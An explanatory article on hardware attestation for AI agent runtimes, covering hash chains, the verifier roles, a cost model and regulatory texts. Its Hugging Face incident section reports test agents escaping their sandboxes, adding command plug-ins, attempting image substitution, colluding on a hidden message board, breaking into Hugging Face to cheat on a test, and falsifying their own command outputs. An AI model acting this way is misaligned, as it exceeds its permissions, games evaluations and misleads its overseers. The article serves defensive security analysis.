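# Demanding proof that an AI agent's runtime has not been tampered with

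## How a machine proves what software it is running

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and software state. Network administrators use it to check that their routers started with the manufacturer's software. It has also begun to matter for AI agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them plan, call tools and act with little human input. Agents often do business with people who don't control the machine they run on, and those people may want an integrity proof, which is evidence that the agent's software, or a named part of it, matches an approved version.

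Suppose a retailer asks a payments company to accept payment orders directly from its purchasing agent, which runs on a server rented from a cloud provider. No employee will look at each order. The retailer promises that the agent is the version an outside auditor reviewed, including a guardrail (a program that checks the agent's actions and blocks forbidden ones) that stops any order above €10,000. The retailer is the operator because it runs the agent and controls its deployment. The payments company is the relying party because it must base a decision on whatever proof it gets. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) description of remote attestation, begins with a very similar case, in which a bank system refuses to deal with a machine not known to be in a good state.

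Without attestation, the retailer can offer its word and its logs. Its word may be sincere but wrong, since an intruder could have altered the agent without the retailer knowing. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that every field in the agent's log comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. If somebody has swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the log can be complete and correctly signed but still misleading. Sokolov compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and attestation to the sealed flight recorder, which the crew neither builds nor opens. Login credentials have a similar weakness. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

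### Agent, runtime and tampering

The runtime is everything that runs to make the agent work: the firmware that starts the machine, the operating system, and the agent program, along with its guardrails, settings and tools. It also includes the model weights (the numbers a model has learned) if the machine holds them. If the retailer's agent sends its questions to a model on another company's computers, the weights are outside the runtime, and evidence from the retailer's server cannot cover them.

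In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn against treating four things as one with a single identity: the trained model, the agent (that model with a particular system prompt, or standing instructions, and particular tools), the workload (one running copy) and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Two agents can use the same trained model but behave quite differently. One agent can also run as thousands of copies at once, often in Kubernetes pods (sets of one or more containers that are deployed and run together). Evidence about one pod does not apply to the others.

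Tampering means any change to the approved runtime made without the approver's consent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates some typical changes: a different model, a replaced or patched tool, and an altered system prompt. The definition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads. These instructions can make the agent act against its user without changing any approved file on the machine, so comparing software versions will not reveal them.

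What a tamperer can change depends on which parts of the machine they control. The operator, here the retailer, can tamper most easily because it has administrator rights over the server and keeps the logs. It might substitute a cheaper model, or raise the guardrail's limit because it was holding up orders. An outsider who breaks in may gain the same rights, but then the retailer is a victim and would also want to know. The cloud provider controls the layer beneath both. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several customers, can read and change everything in the customer's memory. A rogue employee of the provider could therefore alter the agent without logging in to the retailer's system.

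The agent itself is the fourth party that might tamper with the runtime. An agent with permission to write files and run commands might edit its own settings or disable its guardrail by mistake, because of an injected instruction, or because the guardrail blocks its task. Birkholz and colleagues ask designers to isolate the software being measured from whatever measures it, so that the software cannot tamper with its measurer. For an agent, this means its tools must not be able to reach the program that records the agent's state.

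### Hashes, signatures and the hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. This can be done with the older SHA-1, so *RFC 9683*, an IETF guide to checking routers and similar equipment, advises against chips that depend on SHA-1. A measurement is a machine's record of the hash of a piece of its software or settings. The reference value is the measurement that the approved version should produce.

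A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. Measurements need to be signed because anyone could make up an unsigned one.

A runtime has a great many parts, while a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that stores measurements on many computers, has between eight and twenty-four registers to put them in. The machine therefore folds many measurements into one register. Software cannot write to the register directly. It can only extend it, by the rule

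R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose that three components start in turn: the operating system K, the guardrail G and the agent program A. From a fixed starting value R₀, the register goes through

R₁ = H(R₀ || H(K))

R₂ = H(R₁ || H(G))

R₃ = H(R₂ || H(A))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the table below uses a toy rule with three-digit numbers. The rule multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. The fingerprints are 412 for the operating system, 085 for the approved guardrail and 633 for the agent program. If somebody raises the guardrail's limit from €10,000 to €100,000, its fingerprint becomes 750.

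| Register after | Approved guardrail | Altered guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
| Operating system | 412 | 412 |
| Guardrail | 7 × 412 + 085 = 2969, so 969 | 7 × 412 + 750 = 3634, so 634 |
| Agent program | 7 × 969 + 633 = 7416, so 416 | 7 × 634 + 633 = 5071, so 071 |

The agent program is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each step's value depends on the steps before it. Starting the approved components in a different order also changes the final value, which becomes 704 if the agent program starts before the guardrail.

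Under the toy rule, the altered guardrail could repair the register once it is running by extending it with 978 instead of the agent program's 633, which would bring it to 416, the approved value. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a number. The altered guardrail also cannot keep itself out of the register, because each stage measures the next one before starting it, so the altered version is in the register before it executes a single instruction.

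A final value of 071 shows that something has changed but not what, so the machine also keeps an event log, which lists the individual measurements in order. The checker recomputes the chain from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is accurate, and the checker can find the guardrail's wrong fingerprint in it. A forged log that listed the approved guardrail would produce 416, which would not match. The checker also needs the log because operating systems do not always start programs in the same order. As Fedorkow and colleagues note, there may therefore be no single correct final value, so the checker has to judge the entries one by one.

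### One attestation, from request to decision

Birkholz and colleagues name three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the retailer's server. The verifier checks the evidence and reports a result. The relying party, here the payments company, acts on that result.

1. The retailer's agent asks to submit orders. The payments company gets a nonce, a fresh random number, from the verifier and passes it to the retailer's server.
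2. The security chip on the server reads its registers, adds the nonce and signs both with a private key that never leaves the chip. The server sends back this signed statement (a "quote", in TPM terms) and the event log.
3. The payments company forwards the evidence to the verifier without trying to interpret it.
4. The verifier checks that the manufacturer has certified the chip's key, that the signature is good, that the nonce is the right one and that the log adds up to the signed registers. It then compares the measurements with the reference values and signs a result.
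5. The payments company applies its own policy to the result. It might accept the agent's orders, accept them only up to €500, or refuse them.

This arrangement is the "background-check model". In the alternative "passport model", the server sends its evidence to the verifier beforehand and shows the signed result to each relying party, which suits an agent with many counterparties. Birkholz and colleagues describe an architecture but do not define a message format. Standard formats have been slower to arrive. In May 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* working group still listed a common format for results as a draft.

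The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the retailer's server could record a good answer on the day of the audit and send it again every day after. Sokolov tested both failures in a small experiment. With a different measurement in place of the model's, the signature was valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce failed the freshness check. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM and an invented digest instead of a real model file, so it confirms that the logic works but does not show whether any actual machine is secure.

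The origin of the reference values is easy to get wrong. If the retailer simply supplies them, a match shows only that the retailer runs what it said it would run, which might be anything. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specifications, argues that a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to an audit or to published code. It recommends backing published programs with a transparency log, a record from which no entry can be removed unnoticed. Such a log stops an operator from deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it existed, but it does not ensure that anyone has inspected the program.

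The relying party must also decide what to do with the results. The Trusted Computing Group observes that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a file that nobody opens. One way to act on them is attestation-gated key release, in which the relying party hands over a decryption key or credential only after the receiving machine's evidence passes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that protects a machine-learning model on customers' devices in this way. The payments company could likewise withhold the credential that the agent needs to submit orders until the evidence passes, so an altered agent could not submit them.

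### Whom the relying party has to trust

Attestation moves trust to other parties and does not do away with it, as Sokolov concedes, and the new parties depend on the hardware.

With a TPM, the payments company trusts the chip's maker to have kept the signing keys safe. It also trusts the code that takes the first measurement, since nothing has measured that code. Fedorkow and colleagues stress that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee this first step, and if someone subverts it, every later measurement is worthless. A TPM records what the machine's software sends it but doesn't isolate any of that software, so the operating system has to be trustworthy as well as measured. Some TPMs are software substitutes for the chip, and the company must then also trust whoever runs them.

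A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent other software on the machine from reading or altering its contents. An agent running inside a TEE does not depend on the operating system outside being trustworthy. The relying party must trust the processor's manufacturer and the code inside the TEE, but little else.

A confidential virtual machine, such as one built on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, extends that protection to a whole virtual machine. According to Asad and colleagues, who work for a company in this business, a relying party using AMD's version must trust AMD's chips, firmware and handling of keys, as well as the software inside the virtual machine. It need not trust the cloud provider's hypervisor or administrators, but it must trust the provider not to attack the running hardware physically. Researchers have already defeated the protections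 of some of these chips, both through physical attacks and through firmware flaws.

This protects the retailer and the payments company from the host. It doesn't necessarily protect the payments company from the retailer, because the retailer chose the software inside. An approved image that lets the retailer log in as administrator will still pass the check, and the retailer can then change the guardrail. The image constrains the retailer only if it allows no such access, so whoever approves it has to look for this.

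### Loaded, still running, done

A nonce proves that the chip signed the evidence after the request went out, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that it does not prove when the machine collected the values. If the retailer's server started on 1 March and the payments company sends its nonce on 20 March, a signature made seconds ago may cover measurements that are nineteen days old.

The payments company therefore has proof of what the machine loaded, but this proof may cover less than it seems to. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch of an AMD confidential virtual machine covers the firmware, the core of the operating system with its start-up files and settings, and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover file systems that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. Model weights are large and often arrive in one of these ways, so they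 are missing from the evidence unless a program already in the chain hashes them before use and records the result.

Proving what is still running is harder. If an attacker altered the guardrail in the server's memory on 10 March, the registers would read the same on 20 March as they did on 1 March. Linux can measure each program as it launches, so a new program started on 10 March would appear in the log, but a change to a program already in memory would not. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous memory checking out of their scope, as a problem researchers are still working on. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) attempts it for the ARM processors common in phones and small devices. It keeps the measuring code and its records in memory that the application cannot write to, which aims to keep measurements reliable even after the application has been compromised.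 Without such methods, a relying party can ask for a restart and a new measurement, which limits how long an undetected change can last.

Proof of which software is running does not establish what the agent did. The payments company might have flawless evidence that the approved agent and guardrail are running and still not know whether a given order came from them, or whether anyone had authorised it. Some designs link the two kinds of proof. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the user sends a nonce with each request, and the system returns a report that joins measurements of the input and the result to those of the model and the agent's policy. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) signs a hash of each response in a similar way. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), written for agents on supercomputers, goes further and attests whether the agent's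 observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Such evidence is needed even when nobody has tampered with anything because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can give different outputs on the same input. An untouched and fully approved agent may pay an invoice correctly one day and get the same invoice wrong the next.

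## Deciding whether a proof is needed

An integrity proof costs money to produce and more to check, so the payments company should ask for one only when it faces a risk that cheaper measures leave open. Four conditions have to hold:

- The relying party cannot inspect the machine. If the payments company could log in to the retailer's server and compare the files itself, it would have no use for signed evidence about them.
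- Somebody who controls the machine, or could break into it, would gain by changing the software.
- The harm would be large or hard to reverse. The retailer can send back surplus printer paper, but nobody can recall a leaked trade secret.
- The answer would change a decision. The payments company could refuse orders or withhold a credential when the proof fails. If it would accept the orders anyway, because the retailer is its biggest customer, the proof is an expense with no effect.

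The retailer must also be able to supply the proof. Its server needs a TPM or a processor with a TEE, somebody has to publish reference values for every approved version of the agent, and the payments company must run or hire a verifier. Suitable hardware is common in data centres but not everywhere. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an article from a company that runs cryptocurrency-trading services inside TEEs, notes that Intel dropped its first TEE technology from consumer processors. It adds that a valid report does not reveal where a machine is, which matters if the operator keeps the server in its own building and can attack the chip. For agents, reference values are more often the obstacle, because an agent that changes every week needs new ones every week. Without reference values, the payments company would do better to lower the retailer's order limit or refuse the agent.

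A supervisor's expectations may determine whether a proof is needed, regardless of this test. Otherwise, the relying party should consider the alternatives before asking for one.

### When something cheaper is enough

The payments company's simplest option is to enforce the limit itself. It sees the amount of every order, so it can reject anything above €10,000 without knowing whether the retailer's guardrail works. It could also ask a retailer employee to confirm each large order. Approving each action is enough when the actions are few and the approver can see everything that matters about them. It fails when a harmful action looks ordinary. A tampered agent could send a thousand orders of €900 each to a fraudulent supplier, and an employee who has to confirm a thousand orders will soon stop reading them.

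Liability works well between companies that know each other. Flashbots points out that a business renting machines from a large cloud provider has a contract and can go to court if something goes wrong, so it rarely needs technical evidence about the provider's conduct. But this only works if the contract binds the party at fault and that party can pay. In one Flashbots service, traders upload secret trading programs to a machine that Flashbots operates. Some of them earn a year's income from a handful of trades, so a single leak could ruin them. Participants in these markets also often use pseudonyms and have no contract with the hardware's owner. Flashbots sees a similar problem when health institutes pool patient data to train a model and separate organisations run the software, the host and the building.

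Agents make liability harder to apply. An agent may pass a task and its credentials to a second agent, which may pass them to a third. *Who Governs the Machine?* observes that the people who set up such chains rarely assign responsibility for each step. A claimant also has to show that somebody changed the software, and without a proof the main evidence is likely to be the operator's own logs.

An audit is enough if the software seldom changes and the operator has little reason to change it between audits. The auditor can also judge whether the guardrail is any good, which attestation cannot do. But an audit cannot show what software ran after it ended, so a relying party often needs a proof as well.

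The relying party can also host the agent itself. A hospital that runs a diagnostic agent on its own servers can examine them whenever it likes. However, the hospital needs staff who can run the agent, and the model's owner has to agree to hand over the weights. The owner then cannot see the machine that runs its model, and may set conditions of its own.

### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation helps to decide whether the remaining risk justifies a proof. Let p be the chance that somebody tampers with the runtime and causes harm in a given year, d the share of such cases that the proof would catch in time, L the loss from one case, and c the yearly cost of the proof. The proof is worth demanding when

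p × d × L > c

which means that L must exceed c / (p × d). If p is 0.5%, d is 60% and c is $30,000, the break-even loss is

$30,000 / (0.005 × 0.6) = $10 million.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result moves a long way when they change.

| Case | p | d | c | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5% | 60% | $30,000 | $10 million |
| Tampering more likely | 2% | 60% | $30,000 | $2.5 million |
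| Tampering less likely | 0.1% | 60% | $30,000 | $50 million |
| Proof catches less | 0.5% | 20% | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Proof costs less | 0.5% | 60% | $5,000 | $1.7 million |
| All inputs favourable | 2% | 90% | $5,000 | $0.28 million |
| All inputs unfavourable | 0.1% | 20% | $150,000 | $750 million |

The last two results differ by a factor of 2,700, and a reasonable person could defend either set of inputs. The formula can therefore rule out requiring a proof for an agent that could lose at most $50,000, and it can support requiring one for an agent that could lose a billion dollars. For agents between those extremes, it mostly shows which input needs a better estimate.

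The chance of tampering, p, is a guess. People who tamper with software try to hide it, so even a company that has never found a case cannot set p to zero. The company should estimate p as it would be with any cheaper measures already in place.

The share caught, d, is also a guess, but the relying party can improve it by listing the ways to tamper and checking which would alter a measurement. A substituted file would if the evidence covers it, but a change in memory usually would not. If the payments company thinks substituted files account for 60% of the danger, it can set d at 60%. It should lower the figure if the check comes too late, because a weekly proof does little against an agent that can empty an account in an afternoon.

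The cost, c, is the easiest input to estimate because suppliers will quote for much of it. Their quotes exclude the work of keeping reference values up to date and the business lost when a legitimate update fails the check because nobody published its new hash. Much of the cost is fixed, so the cost per customer falls as more customers share the system. If twenty similar retailers shared one $30,000 system, each retailer's share would be $1,500 and its break-even loss would drop to $500,000.

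The relying party partly controls the size of the loss, L. Suppose the payments company limits the retailer's orders to $200,000 a day and reconciles the accounts every five days. The company can then lose about $1 million before anybody notices. On the starting figures, that loss is too small to justify a $30,000 proof for one retailer, but large enough if twenty retailers share the system.

The formula treats a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000. A small company that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million should not treat them as equal, and neither should a regulator when the loss is somebody's health. A regulator should also count losses to third parties, which the operator may have no reason to include.

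### Grant evaluation with a secret model

Public research funders have begun to consider using language models to help score grant proposals. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains that applicants who can study the model and its scoring rubric will write proposals to score well with the model. But if the funder keeps both secret, a rejected applicant has only the funder's word that it used the declared rubric and did not alter the scores.

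Bicakci's design, which is a proposal rather than a working system, runs the model inside a TEE. When the funder adopts its policy, it publishes signed hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt and program in a transparency log. The hashes commit the funder to a particular rubric without revealing its text. For each funding proposal, the TEE signs a record linking a hash of the submitted file, the measurements of the model and rubric, and the resulting scores. An appeals board can use this record to check that the funder used the declared rubric and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

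The case for a proof is fairly good here. Applicants cannot inspect the system because it is deliberately secret. An employee might want to favour a friend's proposal, or somebody might load last year's rubric by mistake. The proof would also affect a decision, because an appeals board that found a mismatch could order a new evaluation. An audit alone would not be enough. An auditor sworn to secrecy could judge whether the rubric was fair, but could not tell which version had scored any one of thousands of proposals.

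The size of the harm is less clear. In Bicakci's design a human panel makes the final funding decision, so a false score does damage only if the panel follows it, and an appeal can undo some of that damage. On the starting figures above, tampering would have to cause $10 million of harm to justify the proof. Tampering with a programme that gives out $2 million a year in small grants could hardly cause that much, even counting legal costs and lost confidence. Bicakci likewise suggests lighter checks for small seed grants and full attestation for large programmes.

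The case is weaker on supply. The design works on processors already on sale, and a public audit authority could act as verifier, but the funder writes the list of approved hashes. Bicakci recognises that the funder would have a conflict of interest if it also maintained the list, and would prefer an independent body to hold it, but institutions would have to agree on one. There is also a technical gap, because the funder cleans each file before scoring with software that runs outside the TEE. The cleaning is meant to remove instructions to the model that applicants may have hidden in a document, for instance in white text. Someone who tampered with this software and its log could remove a damaging paragraph from a proposal, and the signed record might still look correct.

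Even a flawless record would not show that the scores were fair, because a rubric that favours famous universities passes the check every time. An appeals board that hears a complaint about bias needs to examine the rubric, and the proof only establishes which rubric that is.

### What a proof would have shown in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated separately.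 Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face had no chance to demand a proof, because the agents never asked it to accept them as agents. They exploited flaws in its software and used login credentials that its users had exposed on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it first disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face could have made the exposed credentials useless on other devices by tying each one to a key in its owner's device, but this does not require measuring the device's software, and it would not have fixed the flaws.

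OpenAI could inspect its own machines, so it fails the first condition of the test. An outside regulator would have had a stronger reason to ask for proof, but the evidence would probably have shown no tampering on the main points. The models were the ones OpenAI meant to test, and nobody had altered them. OpenAI had deliberately run them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, to measure their full abilities, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The approved runtime therefore lacked those safeguards, and a machine without them would have matched its reference values.

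A proof might have revealed some of what the agents did to the systems around them. OpenAI's technical report describes how, from 26 June, agents added plug-ins to the package service that let them run commands on it. OpenAI's security staff found these on 5 July. If the evidence had covered the package service and recorded each plug-in as it loaded, a mismatch could have appeared up to nine days earlier. Starting on 9 July, agents also tried to substitute their own container image (a ready-to-run packaged program) for a trusted one. A machine that checked the image's hash before starting it would have refused the substitute, although OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. By the time of the escape that led to Hugging Face, OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, and the agents exploited another flaw that nobody had known about. A hash check would not have detected that flaw, because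 approved software has the correct hash even when it contains an unknown flaw.

An earlier warning might not have helped either. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the tests, but OpenAI reports that the on-call team advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. A failed proof would have been sure to change the outcome only if it halted the tests automatically. Monitoring behaviour looks better suited to the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors of model reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate concerns behaviour OpenAI had already studied, so the monitors may do less well against something new.

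OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, used the incident to promote TRACE, a standard it developed for recording evidence about AI agents. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. This is correct in general, and the incident offers some support for it. Greenblatt found that some agents falsified the displayed results of their own commands, which is a good reason to keep records where agents cannot reach them.

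The incident is still a weak argument for runtime proofs. OpenAI had never applied its monitors to these tests, so it did not need evidence that they were off. Many of the sandbox restrictions were in force, and the agents got around them through a service they had permission to use. Proof that those restrictions were in place would have been accurate but falsely reassuring. Showing what the system did requires a record of its actions, which TRACE is also meant to supply.

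OPAQUE's argument applies better to the promises OpenAI has made since. OpenAI now requires monitoring of model reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI follows this rule, and skipping the monitor would save computing power. A regulator could ask OpenAI to release a model's weights to a test machine only once there is evidence that the monitor has loaded. This check would not have prevented the July breach, because the monitoring rule did not yet exist.

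## What regulators and industry bodies ask for now

No law or official text discussed here requires an operator to prove an AI agent's integrity with hardware attestation, and most of these texts are non-binding advice. A payments company that wants this proof from the retailer therefore has to demand it in its contract.

Regulators and industry bodies make three kinds of demands that bear on tampering. Some specify an outcome, such as a system that resists alteration, and leave the means to the operator. Others require somebody to keep logs and perhaps protect them. A few specify a technique, such as remote attestation. A demand for attestation comes closest to what the payments company wants, because an operator can meet the other two kinds without showing an outsider anything about its software.

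### Attestation by name

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains the clearest call for attestation among these texts. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published it jointly in May 2026. Its recommended practices for managing agents' privileges include cryptographic attestation, in which agents "must prove that they are running expected and unmodified code". The recommendation is not binding, and a disclaimer describes the guide as general material, not legal advice.

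The one-line recommendation does not mention hardware, so an operator could argue that a statement signed by ordinary software is enough. It also does not specify who should check the evidence, how often, against which reference values, or what should happen after a failure. It refers only to "code", which is narrower than the runtime. A neighbouring line recommends cryptographic integrity checks for task definitions and constraints, which would cover the guardrail's €10,000 limit, but neither line mentions model weights.

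The agencies illustrate their advice with invented incidents, one of which resembles the retailer's case. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they record every action under the agent's own identity. Attestation would help if the tool ran on the attested machine and the evidence covered it. If the tool were a service on somebody else's computer, the check would pass because the agent's code would be unmodified.

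Attestation would not help in another of the agencies' examples, because nobody has tampered with any software. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, so the remedy would have been narrower permissions.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but an agent limited to such tasks can rarely do enough damage to justify the cost of an integrity proof. The recommendation to demand one makes more sense for organisations that have already gone beyond this advice, such as a payments company that accepts orders no employee has read.

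The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only asked questions so far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a possible NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware or software and how anyone would enforce that. They took comments until 2 April 2026. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would not be binding either.

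Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards they might use. SPIFFE is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE offers "workload attestation", but the phrase can mislead because SPIRE typically recognises a program by details that the host's own software reports, such as the Kubernetes account it runs under. This helps to tell one workload from another, but it does not by itself show that the workload is the approved version or that the host has not been tampered with.

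The project's scope is a bigger limitation for the payments company. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. An enterprise that controls its own machines has less need of attestation. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, and for the payments company, the retailer's agent is one of these.

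### Systems that resist alteration

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that creates new legal duties for AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The article lists some attacks, including the corruption of training data and of pre-trained components, but does not specify a particular defence such as hashing or attestation.

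The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers an intruder who raises the guardrail's limit, but not a retailer that raises the limit on its own system. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions fixed the limit at €10,000, a retailer that raised it would be in breach, but the Act does not give the payments company a way to find out.

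The Act's definition of high risk also excludes most purchasing agents. It covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 12, 15 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, an agent that scores loan applicants does not yet have to meet them.

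American bank supervisors have been more cautious. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026) to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. According to a footnote, a September 2026 executive order introduced the term "super intelligence" to cover both what the law had called artificial intelligence and its future promise.

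The framework creates no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), still reads the framework as a guide to what examiners may ask. The firm's summary of the cybersecurity component says a bank's controls may extend to "data and model integrity". The OCC also groups testing, documentation, supplier risk and internal audit under assurance, meaning evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". An integrity proof would fit in that group, but a bank could satisfy an examiner without one.

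The OCC and two other US banking regulators overhauled their guidance on managing model risk in 2026, but the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that they explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI. A bank's agent therefore falls outside that guidance, and the framework that does discuss agents sets no expectations. General duties to run a bank safely still apply.

The framework's main principle is still useful to a relying party. The OCC suggests judging risk by what could go wrong, how much the agent decides for itself and how closely people watch it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The break-even calculation leads to the same conclusion, because the possible loss depends on what the agent can do.

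*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2026, explains how existing duties apply to agents. Some of these duties are binding, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even when a supplier built the AI system, and that they should be able to show that they understand the system's autonomy, its risks and the controls needed in real time and under stress. More detailed rules look unlikely for now. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its account of a long review of the subject, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), reports that there will be no separate AI rulebook, but it expects an FCA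 guide to good and poor practice.

The FCA comes closest to the payments company's problem when it discusses customers who send agents to deal with a firm. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist, what the agent may do, and how customers get help when something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this could create. The retailer's agent could satisfy all of this even after somebody had altered its guardrail, because it would still be an agent with the retailer's consent and a €10,000 limit on paper.

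A similar weakness affects the advice to consumers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) says they can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. Unless the bank enforces those limits itself, they protect the consumer only while the software that enforces them is intact. Neither Albu nor Business Quarter reports any mention of attestation. The FCA has left firms to decide whether to accept agents' payments, so a firm that is unsure could require attestation before accepting them.

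### Logs and other records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, among other things. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article specifies how to protect the logs from alteration, and a log of modifications is of limited use if someone has modified the software that writes it.

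The Five Eyes agencies go further. They recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a human has reviewed it. They also suggest using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with the system's logs. These measures protect the logs from the agent and from anyone who has taken control of it, but not from an operator with administrator rights, who can edit the logs directly. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", but do not propose an answer.

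The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, has concentrated on records and human approval. In June 2026 it published draft practices for all types of financial institution. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, under these practices a firm should be able to show what an agent was allowed to do, which data and tools it used, where it needed human approval, what it did, and what record remains.

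The final version followed on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" because, it said, agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

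The retailer's €10,000 guardrail could serve as a trigger of this kind if it sent larger orders to an employee instead of blocking them. But somebody could alter the software so that some of those orders skip approval, and the approval records would not show the change. The firm could produce a complete file of approvals for the orders that reached an employee and know nothing about the others. This is a good reason to put the trigger on a machine that the agent's operator does not control, or to attest it where that is impossible.

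The FSB's twelve practices are not binding. A July presentation, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. In its response to the draft, the campaign group Better Markets complained that the practices were clear but hard to enforce, since the FSB itself called them a "menu". The complaint is fair, but the FSB cannot make law, so national regulators would have to turn the practices into rules.

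The table sorts the demands in these texts.

| Text | Legal status | Outcome | Record | Named technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 15 and 26 | Binding law, not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Resist alteration by third parties | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Agents stay within authorised actions | Logs that agents cannot write to | Attestation of code |
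| FCA | Explanation of existing duties, some binding | Controls that work in real time and under stress | Monitoring of customer outcomes | None reported |
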